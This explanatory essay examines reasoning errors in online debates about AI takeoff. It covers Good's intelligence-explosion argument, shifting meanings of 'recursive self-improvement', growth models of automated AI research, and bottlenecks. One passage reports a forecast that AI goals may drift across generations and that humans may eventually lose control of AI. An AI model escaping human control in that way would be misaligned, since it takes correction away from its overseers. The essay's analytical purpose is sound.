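# Common reasoning errors in online debates about AI takeoff, and how to check for them

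## What the takeoff debate is about, and what counts as an error in it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how smoothly this would happen. Some expect an intelligence explosion lasting a few years or even months, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then build better ones at a rising rate. Others expect change at about the pace of earlier technologies, or expect progress to level off. The process that would drive an intelligence explosion is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In RSI, AI helps make better AI, though writers disagree on how strong or autonomous the loop must be to count.

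The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". The philosopher David Chalmers examined it premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010), which remains a good guide to the argument's strengths and weaknesses.

### Good's argument in six steps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument is as follows, with its unstated parts filled in.

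1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine can design a still better one, and the gains do not dwindle from one generation to the next.
5. The generations follow one another quickly.
6. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

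Step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from the first two steps and the definition. But in the famous passage, Good didn't argue for step 4 or step 5. He went straight from step 3 to the explosion, which he said would "unquestionably" follow.

Chalmers supplied the premise that step 4 needs and named it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most promising place to attack the argument, and he gave three ways it could fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on.

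Even if every generation of machines builds a better one, there may be no intelligence explosion, because the gains can shrink. A steady gain of 10% per generation multiplies the starting level of capability about a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is still better than its designer, but capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting level.

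Step 5 has a separate argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. He quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for warning about takeoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This result assumes that only the designers' thinking takes time. If every round also needs six months in a chip factory, the series no longer has a finite sum. Machines could also become much faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse, so evidence for a speed explosion is not by itself evidence for step 4.

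### When, how fast and how far

Disputants often run together three questions that the six steps keep apart.

"When" refers to the date at which AI reaches a given level, which belongs to step 1. Chalmers collected some predictions. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

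"How fast" concerns the pace after that date, which covers steps 4 and 5. An answer needs a quantity and a rate. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats the choice of quantity as the first part of any such claim, followed by the claims that the quantity will accelerate and that human history will break as a result. Some writers have chosen world economic output. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), suggested in 2008 that the world economy, which then doubled in about fifteen years, could come to double in between a week and a month. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than any growth the world economy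 has had so far, and a reader who knows only the word may well picture something gentler.

"How far" is the question of where improvement stops, or how many generations step 4 holds for. Chalmers calls the far end AI++, an intelligence at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

An answer to one question leaves the others largely open. A person can expect human-level AI in 2070 and a takeoff of weeks, or human-level AI next year and a takeoff of decades. Critics can fairly count Good's missed date against his judgement on "when", though not heavily, since he wrote only that the machine he predicted was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The miss has no bearing on how quickly one generation of machines would follow another. Enthusiasts confuse the same two questions when they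 treat every early arrival of a new ability as proof of a fast takeoff.

### Where people argue, and what changed by late 2026

Chalmers remarked that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops, and much of it still does. The long arguments appear on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded; on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement; and on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander with very long comment threads. Programmers discuss them on Hacker News, a link-sharing site. On X they circulate as single charts and sentences, usually without the accompanying assumptions. The debate also lacks a common vocabulary. Cunningham surveyed publications since 1965 and found that most of the terms had been coined once and never reused.

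For decades the takeoff debate was about machines that did not exist, but by 2026 companies were measuring part of what it was about. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's president had given a similar share for his company in April, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread rapidly on social media after Anthropic's report. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI said the same month that its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, and that it was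 aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. The company also admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

These numbers have made the debate better informed, but they have also given people more to misread. Kahn's article opens by saying that the agents produce three days of research *output* per human day. OpenAI's figure measures *effort*, and three days of effort by junior staff would not be expected to match three days of a senior researcher's results. Share of code is also easy to misread. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The LessWrong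 post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI had sped up engineering work by about 1.6 times but AI progress as a whole by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms (experiments also need computing power), and better algorithms are only part of progress. The estimate is one person's and will date quickly, though the reasons for the gap will hold for longer.

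### What counts as a reasoning error

The most useful definition of a reasoning error for this debate is the use of a form of argument outside the conditions in which it works. Most arguments in takeoff disputes take one of four forms, each of which is sometimes sound.

Extending a trend works when whatever produced the trend keeps operating over the period in question, and when the trend measures the thing the conclusion is about. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability index, and the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It is reasonable to expect a few more points over the next few months. Yudkowsky's 1996 date of 2021 came from the trend in computer hardware, which failed the second condition because, as Chalmers objected, the bottleneck was software. Yudkowsky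 later marked the essay obsolete. A long extension can also be sound if the conclusion is stated together with the assumption it depends on. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from a Claude model that it credits with tasks of 87 working hours, supposes that this length doubles every month, and gets 11,136 hours, or more than five working years, after seven doublings. The paper calls this assumption unlikely and only explores what would follow from it. The error would be to repeat the five-year figure without the assumption.

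A comparison with past cases supports a conclusion only if those cases share the feature the conclusion depends on. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so a blind physical process can produce human-level intelligence. Chalmers uses this, with reservations, to support the claim that people can build it too. The comparison is fair there because the claim is about what is possible. It doesn't provide a rate for step 5, because the time natural selection took doesn't show how long a team of engineers or machines needs for one round of improvement.

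An appeal to a limit is relevant only if the limit falls inside the range in dispute. Chalmers accepts that the infinite doublings of the speed explosion cannot happen if energy is finite. But he adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical maximum, so the limit leaves plenty of room for machines far beyond people. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, overlooked the question of range in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but it averages over a range of problems that nobody will ever face. Yudkowsky answered Chollet with the example of a coin in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. If every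 possible sequence of tosses is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is still even odds, and no method of prediction helps. But the actual world is full of regularities, so a thousand heads are good evidence that the next toss will also be heads.

A broad term does no harm as long as it keeps the same meaning from premise to conclusion. Chalmers lists three senses of "singularity" and says he will use only the core one, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The loose sense is ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity. In July 2026 the head of OpenAI said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). That claim is defensible in the loose sense, but in the core sense it is hard to reconcile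 with OpenAI's own plans, which six weeks later still put an automated researcher in 2028. Anyone who accepts the claim in the loose sense and then prepares for an intelligence explosion has switched meanings, whether or not Altman did.

### What finding an error proves

People on different sides of the debate make these errors. Chollet was a sceptic, while Yudkowsky in 1996 looked forward to the singularity. People who worry about takeoff make them too. Anthropic's June report, which argues that the world should have the option of slowing AI down, concedes that the exponential curves in its data may turn out to be S-curves, which level off. It calls this unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve and "We have not yet seen that curve bend." But an S-curve looks much like an exponential before it bends, so the missing bend is decent evidence that the slowdown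 has not begun but weak evidence about whether one is coming.

A bad argument makes its conclusion neither more nor less likely, so none of this shows that Anthropic is wrong about the future, or that Chollet was. Yudkowsky writes at the start of his reply to Chollet that "an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument", and that one should add up all the valid support for a claim and nothing else. He therefore addressed Chollet's reasons one at a time and did not present the result as a case for the intelligence explosion. Chollet had asked on Twitter whether getting only stupid replies to an argument confirms that one was right, or merely reflects who chooses to argue online. The second seems much more likely, so a person can win every exchange on a forum for years and learn very little about takeoff.

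For the same reason, naming a fallacy does not end a dispute. "That's just extrapolation" is true of both the Epoch AI forecast and the 1996 one, but only one of them was a mistake. The objector still has to say which condition fails in this case and whether the conclusion has other support. *RSI Is the New AGI* collected replies to Anthropic's report, and two of them show the difference between giving a reason for doubt and saying where an argument fails. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in the report along with a lot of sincere belief. He is probably right, and that is a reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show how far off they might be. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, replied that bottlenecks in data and computing power stand in the way. His objection may be mistaken, but it addresses steps 4 and 5, and someone who disagrees can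 find out how much data and computing power each round of improvement needs.

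## Establish which claim "recursive self-improvement" stands for

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that OpenAI saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". The two companies had given similar figures for the share of their code that AI writes, so they may well agree about the facts but mean different things by the phrase. To tell whether they disagree, or whether either is right, a reader first needs to know which claim each company is making.

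### How one phrase can carry two claims

The most common abuse of such a phrase is the motte and bailey, which the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). He compared certain doctrines to a medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp, and the bailey is the pleasant but poorly defended land around it. The owners live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when hard pressed, and return once the attackers have gone. In an argument, someone promotes a bold claim (the bailey) but falls back on a modest one (the motte) when challenged. One of Shackel's examples is *The Social Construction of Reality*, whose title suggests that people make the world, though the book explains early on that it means people's beliefs about the world. Scott Alexander later helped to popularise the idea on his earlier blog, Slate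 Star Codex, with posts such as *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014).

In the takeoff debate, the bold claim might be that AI is about to design its own successors, each faster than the last, without human involvement. The modest claim is that programmers at AI companies get a lot more done with AI. Someone makes Shackel's move if they assert the bold claim, fall back on the modest one when challenged by asking "So you deny that AI writes most of the code?", and repeat the bold claim a week later.

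In a 2014 post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, Shackel clarified that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, and is not itself a fallacy. Someone commits the fallacy by offering arguments for the modest claim (the motte) as if they were arguments for the bold one (the bailey). Shackel calls the crudest version "Motte, therefore Bailey". He also thinks that people who declare their adherence to the same doctrine are collectively open to this criticism, even if some of them only ever defend the modest claim while others assert the bold one.

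That seems fair for a school of thought with declared members, but much less fair on a forum, where a person who thinks that AI speeds up coding hasn't joined any group. The forum post *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a fictional exchange in which a critic attributes a silly view to a group, and a member replies with links to sensible statements by the group. The critic answers that those are just the motte. After that, no evidence can change the critic's mind, because the critic treats every sensible statement as confirming the accusation. It is safer to hold people to their own words. If someone does seem to benefit from a bolder version of their claim that their allies spread, a commenter under the post suggests asking whether they would publicly tell those allies that the bolder version is false.

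The switch from one claim to another often happens across several people. A researcher makes a claim with qualifications, a journalist shortens it, and someone on X quotes the journalist. The claim loses some of its qualifications at each step, a process known as hedge drift, and the public ends up arguing about a claim that the researcher never made. Everyone involved may be honest. But an author who expects this to happen and does nothing about it gets the attention of a bold claim while taking only the risk of making a modest one.

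Press coverage changed some of the claims in Anthropic's June report. In the report, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They wrote that the trend pointed there if "taken far enough, and given enough compute", but that the outcome was not inevitable. Scientific American wrote that AI systems "may be on the cusp" of designing their successors "with little human input", which loosened the definition and made the outcome sound closer. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Favaro and Clark had asked for the *option* of slowing or pausing, and they expected Anthropic to use it only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Scientific American did print Anthropic's sentence about the option in full.

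### Five meanings, from modest to bold

Cunningham's survey of definitions, published the day after Anthropic's report, gives readers most of what they need to sort the uses of "recursive self-improvement". The uses fall into five roughly ordered levels.

The lowest is *feedback*, in which AI helps people to make better AI. In a note about their later work, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, list the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the phrase this way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also used it this way, explaining RSI as "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". This meaning excludes very little. It would cover blacksmiths making their own hammers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) remarks that almost any technology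 in human history could be said to contribute to its own improvement.

*Compounding* is a stronger claim than feedback. In issue 460 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2026) described a "prosaic" version of RSI, which Cunningham quotes as "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". A tool that doubles researchers' output once and never improves provides feedback without compounding. The speedup compounds only if researchers use today's tools to build better AI that helps them more than today's tools do.

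The next meaning is *full automation*, where AI can do all AI research without people. This is Clark's "maximalist" version, in which a system is "smart enough to autonomously design its own successor", and it is the only meaning he and Favaro gave "recursive self-improvement" in Anthropic's report. Full automation can still refer to very different levels of capability. Cunningham quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who distinguishes three milestones in any field of work. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep the field going without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise productivity. Cunningham also quotes Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, whose threshold is AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking at 30 times human speed, or 900 times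 as much thinking. A lab that can barely keep going without staff and a lab with 900 times its former research labour would both be fully automated, but nobody should expect the same consequences from them.

*Accelerating growth* is the claim that capability rises by a larger percentage each year, rather than by the same percentage as in exponential growth. The METR note cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert as using "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) this way. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert sets three conditions for RSI: the loop must be closed, so that models keep producing further models; each round must bring a bigger improvement than the one before; and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency.

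*Self-rewriting*, in which an AI understands the procedure it thinks with and edits it, is the oldest and boldest of the five claims. Cunningham quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 description of a "seed AI", a system designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Simon Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that this is the phrase's proper meaning. He gives the example of a model that realises its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarges it. Today's models cannot do that, because they have no special insight into their own workings. An automated researcher would probably choose training data, adjust settings and improve training exercises, much as human researchers do.

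A higher rung on the ladder need not include the ones below it. AI could do all AI research while progress slowed, if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues make this correction to Good's 1965 argument. Growth could also accelerate for a while with people still doing part of the work. And a program could rewrite itself, improve a little and then stop improving. Evidence for one of the five claims therefore needs a further argument before it supports another.

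### Evidence for one claim, conclusion about another

The Axios article, from May 2026, shows how quickly a reader can be led from a weaker claim to a stronger one. Its headline was "Intelligence explosion". As evidence, it cited Anthropic's observation that AI was contributing to faster AI research, which is feedback. It also reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which is full automation. The observation and the forecast may both be right, but feedback is too common among technologies to be much evidence of an explosion, and the forecast doesn't specify how fast progress would be once the successor exists.

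Clark's own newsletter describes a system built by a startup called Recursive that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The system set new records on three benchmarks, two for training small language models and one for making code run faster on graphics chips. Clark called this "early signs of life on RSI". It is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because the system ran the research loop by itself. But all three tasks have a clear goal and a score that a computer can check repeatedly, and the company said its system does best on such tasks. Clark added that the most important question is whether the results can be repeated where goals are vague and success is hard to measure. The answer would show how far Recursive's system is from full automation, and anyone who reads only the words "signs of life on RSI" won't know that the question is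 open.

Favaro and Clark are more careful in Anthropic's report, because they say that the productivity they measured differs from full automation in one respect, which is judgement, or "research taste". This means knowing which problems and experiments are worth the time. To test it, Anthropic staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. In April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. But staff had chosen these moments because the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. This evidence is relevant to full automation, and it suggests that the models were improving but still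 fell short of it.

Sceptics make the same mistake in the other direction when they answer a modest claim by pointing out that a bolder one hasn't come true. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls RSI "distant" and describes it as a loop that, once begun, "continues ad infinitum". It also calls a pause in AI research a bad idea and the fears behind it "at best unrealistic". An endless loop probably is distant. But Favaro and Clark thought the most likely future was compounding, with people still setting the direction, and they said that both this future and full automation worried them more than a stall. The article grants that AI increasingly multiplies what programmers can do. To answer Anthropic, it needed to show that this multiplication will stay slow or do little harm, and neither follows from an endless loop being distant.

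In a subtler case, Lambert accepts that "models are performing self-improvement" but thinks friction will prevent a fast takeoff, and he counts a loop as RSI only if it loses no efficiency. But a loop can lose efficiency and still speed up. Suppose that a model 10% better than its predecessor would, without friction, build a successor that is 15% better again. If friction takes away a fifth of that gain, the successor is still 12% better and the gains keep growing. If friction takes away half, the successor is only 7.5% better and the gains dwindle. The amount of friction therefore matters much more than whether it exists. Lambert's essay does include arguments about the amount, and a believer in fast takeoff should answer them. He says that agents working in parallel tend to repeat one another, that the research tasks AI can automate are narrow, and that people will keep fighting over who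 gets the computing power.

A person can deny a bold claim without making this mistake. For the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just written a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang said that AI-written code does not yet amount to genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and still have to check the results. He also said that individual developers can now write far more code in the same time, so he accepted feedback while denying full automation. He named AI that can verify its own work as the main thing still missing.

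### Has the term simply widened?

People who use the phrase broadly can reasonably argue that words change their meanings and that Yudkowsky's usage in 2007 doesn't bind anyone now. The broader meaning also dates back to at least 2014, so it isn't a recent trick by AI companies. Cunningham's survey quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, where "recursive self-improvement" already covers an AI that designs an improved version of itself. That is closer to today's talk of successors than to a program editing its own thoughts as it runs.

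Lermen's better complaint is that two conclusions change with the meaning of the term. The first is about speed. Yudkowsky argued that self-rewriting would almost certainly bring a fast takeoff, because the system would be improving itself and would understand its own workings. That argument doesn't cover automated researchers working on a successor they don't understand, because their feedback is slower. The second conclusion is about whether an AI's goals would survive the process. An AI that can read its own workings probably knows how they encode its preferences and could take care to preserve them. Automated researchers would have the same difficulty that people have in giving a new model the intended goals, and each generation could drift a little further from the original. Lermen still expects rapid progress and an eventual loss of human control in both cases, though he asserts the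 loss of control without arguing for it.

Widening a term is harmless if its users give up the conclusions that depended on the narrow meaning, but they are equivocating if they keep them. Shackel has a simple test for this, which is to replace the term with its new definition wherever it appears. He tried it on a passage by Michel Foucault, who had redefined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. After the substitution, the passage was no longer exciting and read as a set of ordinary remarks about institutions.

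The same substitution works on "recursive self-improvement." For example, replacing the term with the feedback claim turns "Recursive self-improvement has begun, so people may soon lose control of AI" into "AI now helps people to build AI, so people may soon lose control of AI." That may still be true, but the argument now obviously needs several more steps, which were easy to miss in the original wording.

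Some broad uses pass this test. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark wrote that AI was speeding up human researchers and that "a kind of 'co-creation RSI' loop has started". The word "co-creation" shows which meaning he has in mind. He added that AI systems do not yet have the creativity that big advances seem to need, and that capabilities might explode, taper out or do something in between. None of these claims depends on the older meaning. Clark's later headline in *Import AI 482* is harder to defend. It said that a benchmark for writing efficient code for Huawei's chips "will help China do its own form of RSI". If "feedback" replaces "RSI", the headline means that China will use AI to make its AI run better, which is true but would alarm few people.

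### Replace the phrase with a claim

*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* quotes Alexander's advice for disputes like these: "Taboo your words, then replace the symbol with the substance." For RSI, this means replacing the phrase with whichever of the five claims is at issue, then saying what one would expect to see if that claim were false. People tend to skip the last step, but it is the most useful one, because two claims that sound alike often need quite different evidence.

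| Meaning | The claim without the phrase | What one would expect to see if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | AI helps people to make better AI | Developers who lose their AI tools get as much done as before |
| Compounding | Better AI keeps adding to the productivity of the labs that build it | New models add little or nothing to what research staff achieve |
| Full automation | AI can do all of AI research without people | Progress stops when people stop choosing problems and checking results |
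| Accelerating growth | AI capability grows by a rising percentage, even with no growth in staff or computing power | The percentage stays flat or falls once staff and computing power stop growing |
| Self-rewriting | AI understands and edits the procedure it thinks with | AI improves models only from the outside, by choosing data and adjusting settings |

OpenAI's sentence about "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" is a good one to practise on. If RSI means feedback here, the sentence is true but hardly news. AI already wrote most of the company's code, so feedback was well under way and "early signs" is an odd description of it.

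If "recursive self-improvement" means compounding, it is a substantial claim that could well be true. The evidence for it would be a series of measurements showing that each new model adds to what the research staff achieve. OpenAI's September figure for agent-workdays cannot show this, because it is a single measurement of effort rather than results.

OpenAI cannot have seen full automation yet, because its own target for an automated researcher is March 2028. If "early signs" refers to full automation, it is a forecast, and one should ask which parts of research still need people and how quickly that list is shrinking. Accelerating growth is hard to observe while companies keep adding computing power. In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain accelerating growth, though it was getting stronger. Lermen's description of current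 models is a good reason to think that there are no signs of self-rewriting yet.

Compounding is therefore the most charitable interpretation that isn't trivial. A critic who can't ask OpenAI what it meant should respond to that interpretation and say that they have chosen it. In a forum thread, a critic can ask the poster, and "Do you mean that the labs are getting steadily faster, or that they will soon not need people?" will probably get a more useful reply than an accusation of motte-and-bailey.

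Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write in the METR note that they and their co-authors decided not to use RSI "in a technical sense" because its many definitions had caused so much confusion, though the phrase remains in their paper's title. They ask instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which is listed in the table as accelerating growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) keeps the term but adds a threshold. Self-amplifying RSI begins when a small improvement in AI's research ability raises future research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Both approaches give people in a debate something they could measure.

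Even more precise terms need careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a much stricter definition than Good's. Someone who uses their definition can deny that an intelligence explosion will ever happen and still expect AI to overtake people within a year.

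## Test the step from faster AI research to runaway progress

When people claim that recursive self-improvement will keep speeding up AI progress as AI takes over AI research, their only evidence is often that a feedback loop exists. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the inference from automated research to the early arrival of superintelligence as almost "the default story of AI progress", and rejects it. Sceptics make a similar leap when they argue that the loop must run down because ideas get harder to find. Either conclusion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one compared with how much harder the next one is, and neither argument makes that comparison.

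### More work in less time

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up even though the second doubling took more work than the first.

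Economists have a standard growth model for this. Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much thinking, and let L be research labour. Then:

growth rate of S = a·L^λ·S^(−β)

The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves.

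While people do the research, L grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to S, because better software runs more researchers. Putting S in place of L gives:

growth rate of S = a·S^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

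Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, that factor is 0.87 when β is 0.8 and 1.19 when β is 1.25.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Time to a 32-fold improvement | 46 months | 60 months | 87 months |
| Time to a 1,024-fold improvement | 70 months | 120 months | 295 months |

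The first column is an explosion in the mathematical sense. The series 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … adds up to about 93 months, a finite sum like the one in Yudkowsky's speed explosion, though physical limits would take effect before then. Even so, a 32-fold improvement would take nearly four years, compared with five at a steady pace, and people living through it would struggle to distinguish it from steady progress for the first year or two.

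A loop in which each doubling takes longer than the last can still be much faster than that. Eth and Davidson also work through a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month, because millions of automated researchers have just started work. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a 32-fold improvement in about ten months. The "fizzle" reaches that level three years before the "explosion" does. Anyone who claims or denies a fast takeoff therefore needs to give a starting pace as well as a view on r.

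### What diminishing returns can show

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues from diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the remaining problems are harder for any researcher, so AI researchers would meet the same decline. Even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

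All of this shows that β is above zero, but it doesn't show whether β is below λ, as an explosion requires. In Thorstad's chip example, capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which puts r near 5. Davidson's estimates of r for hardware are about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips since 2006, though Eth and Davidson warn that these may be somewhat too high. So returns were far above the threshold even in a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that further improvements can take more work even while progress accelerates in calendar time.

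This reply does not answer two of Thorstad's other points. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings and the accuracy of weather prediction. If so, doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. The growth model avoids this problem by counting copies, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, however clever each one is. But the model then provides little evidence about whether machines will become far cleverer than people, the hypothesis Thorstad is attacking. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, concede that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

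Thorstad also makes a good point about duration. He objects to Chalmers's argument that one stretch of fast progress early in the history of computing cannot show that progress will stay fast. A value of r measured today cannot show that either. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, but they see no good reason for the ceiling to lie only slightly above the first fully automated researchers. The two sides therefore disagree about how many doublings come before r drops below 1.

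Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) guesses that there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns is much weaker against that forecast than against growth over many orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

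### What a bottleneck does to the whole

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in AI research ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other 20%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 days for the faster work and 20 for the work that hasn't changed. The project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude wrote code faster than staff could review it.

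An enthusiast who quotes "ten times faster" for the whole project has skipped this calculation, but a sceptic can misapply it too. Thorstad first writes that a single bottleneck is "enough to slow growth", which is right, but in his summary he writes that one is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion", which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The cap of five holds only while the last 20% of the work can't be automated. If AI comes to handle 95% of the work at ten times the speed, the whole project goes nearly seven times faster. Code review, for example, is becoming less of a bottleneck, though it is still one. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes to its code, and a retrospective test suggested that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

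The 3.6 is also a one-off gain. Without further improvement, research stays at the new pace or slows as the problems get harder. Cunningham and colleagues describe something between a one-off gain and runaway progress, a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the process until another part becomes the bottleneck or the first can't be improved any further. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its efficiency.

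### Code, researchers and algorithms

The figures that AI companies published in 2026 make it easy to conflate three quantities: the share of code that AI writes, how much AI speeds up researchers, and how fast algorithms improve.

AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up research only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and that AI takes over 80% of that writing without taking up any of their time. This saves 24% of their time, so they work about 1.3 times faster. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code is compatible with that speed-up and with a much larger one, because AI may also change how people do the rest of their work.

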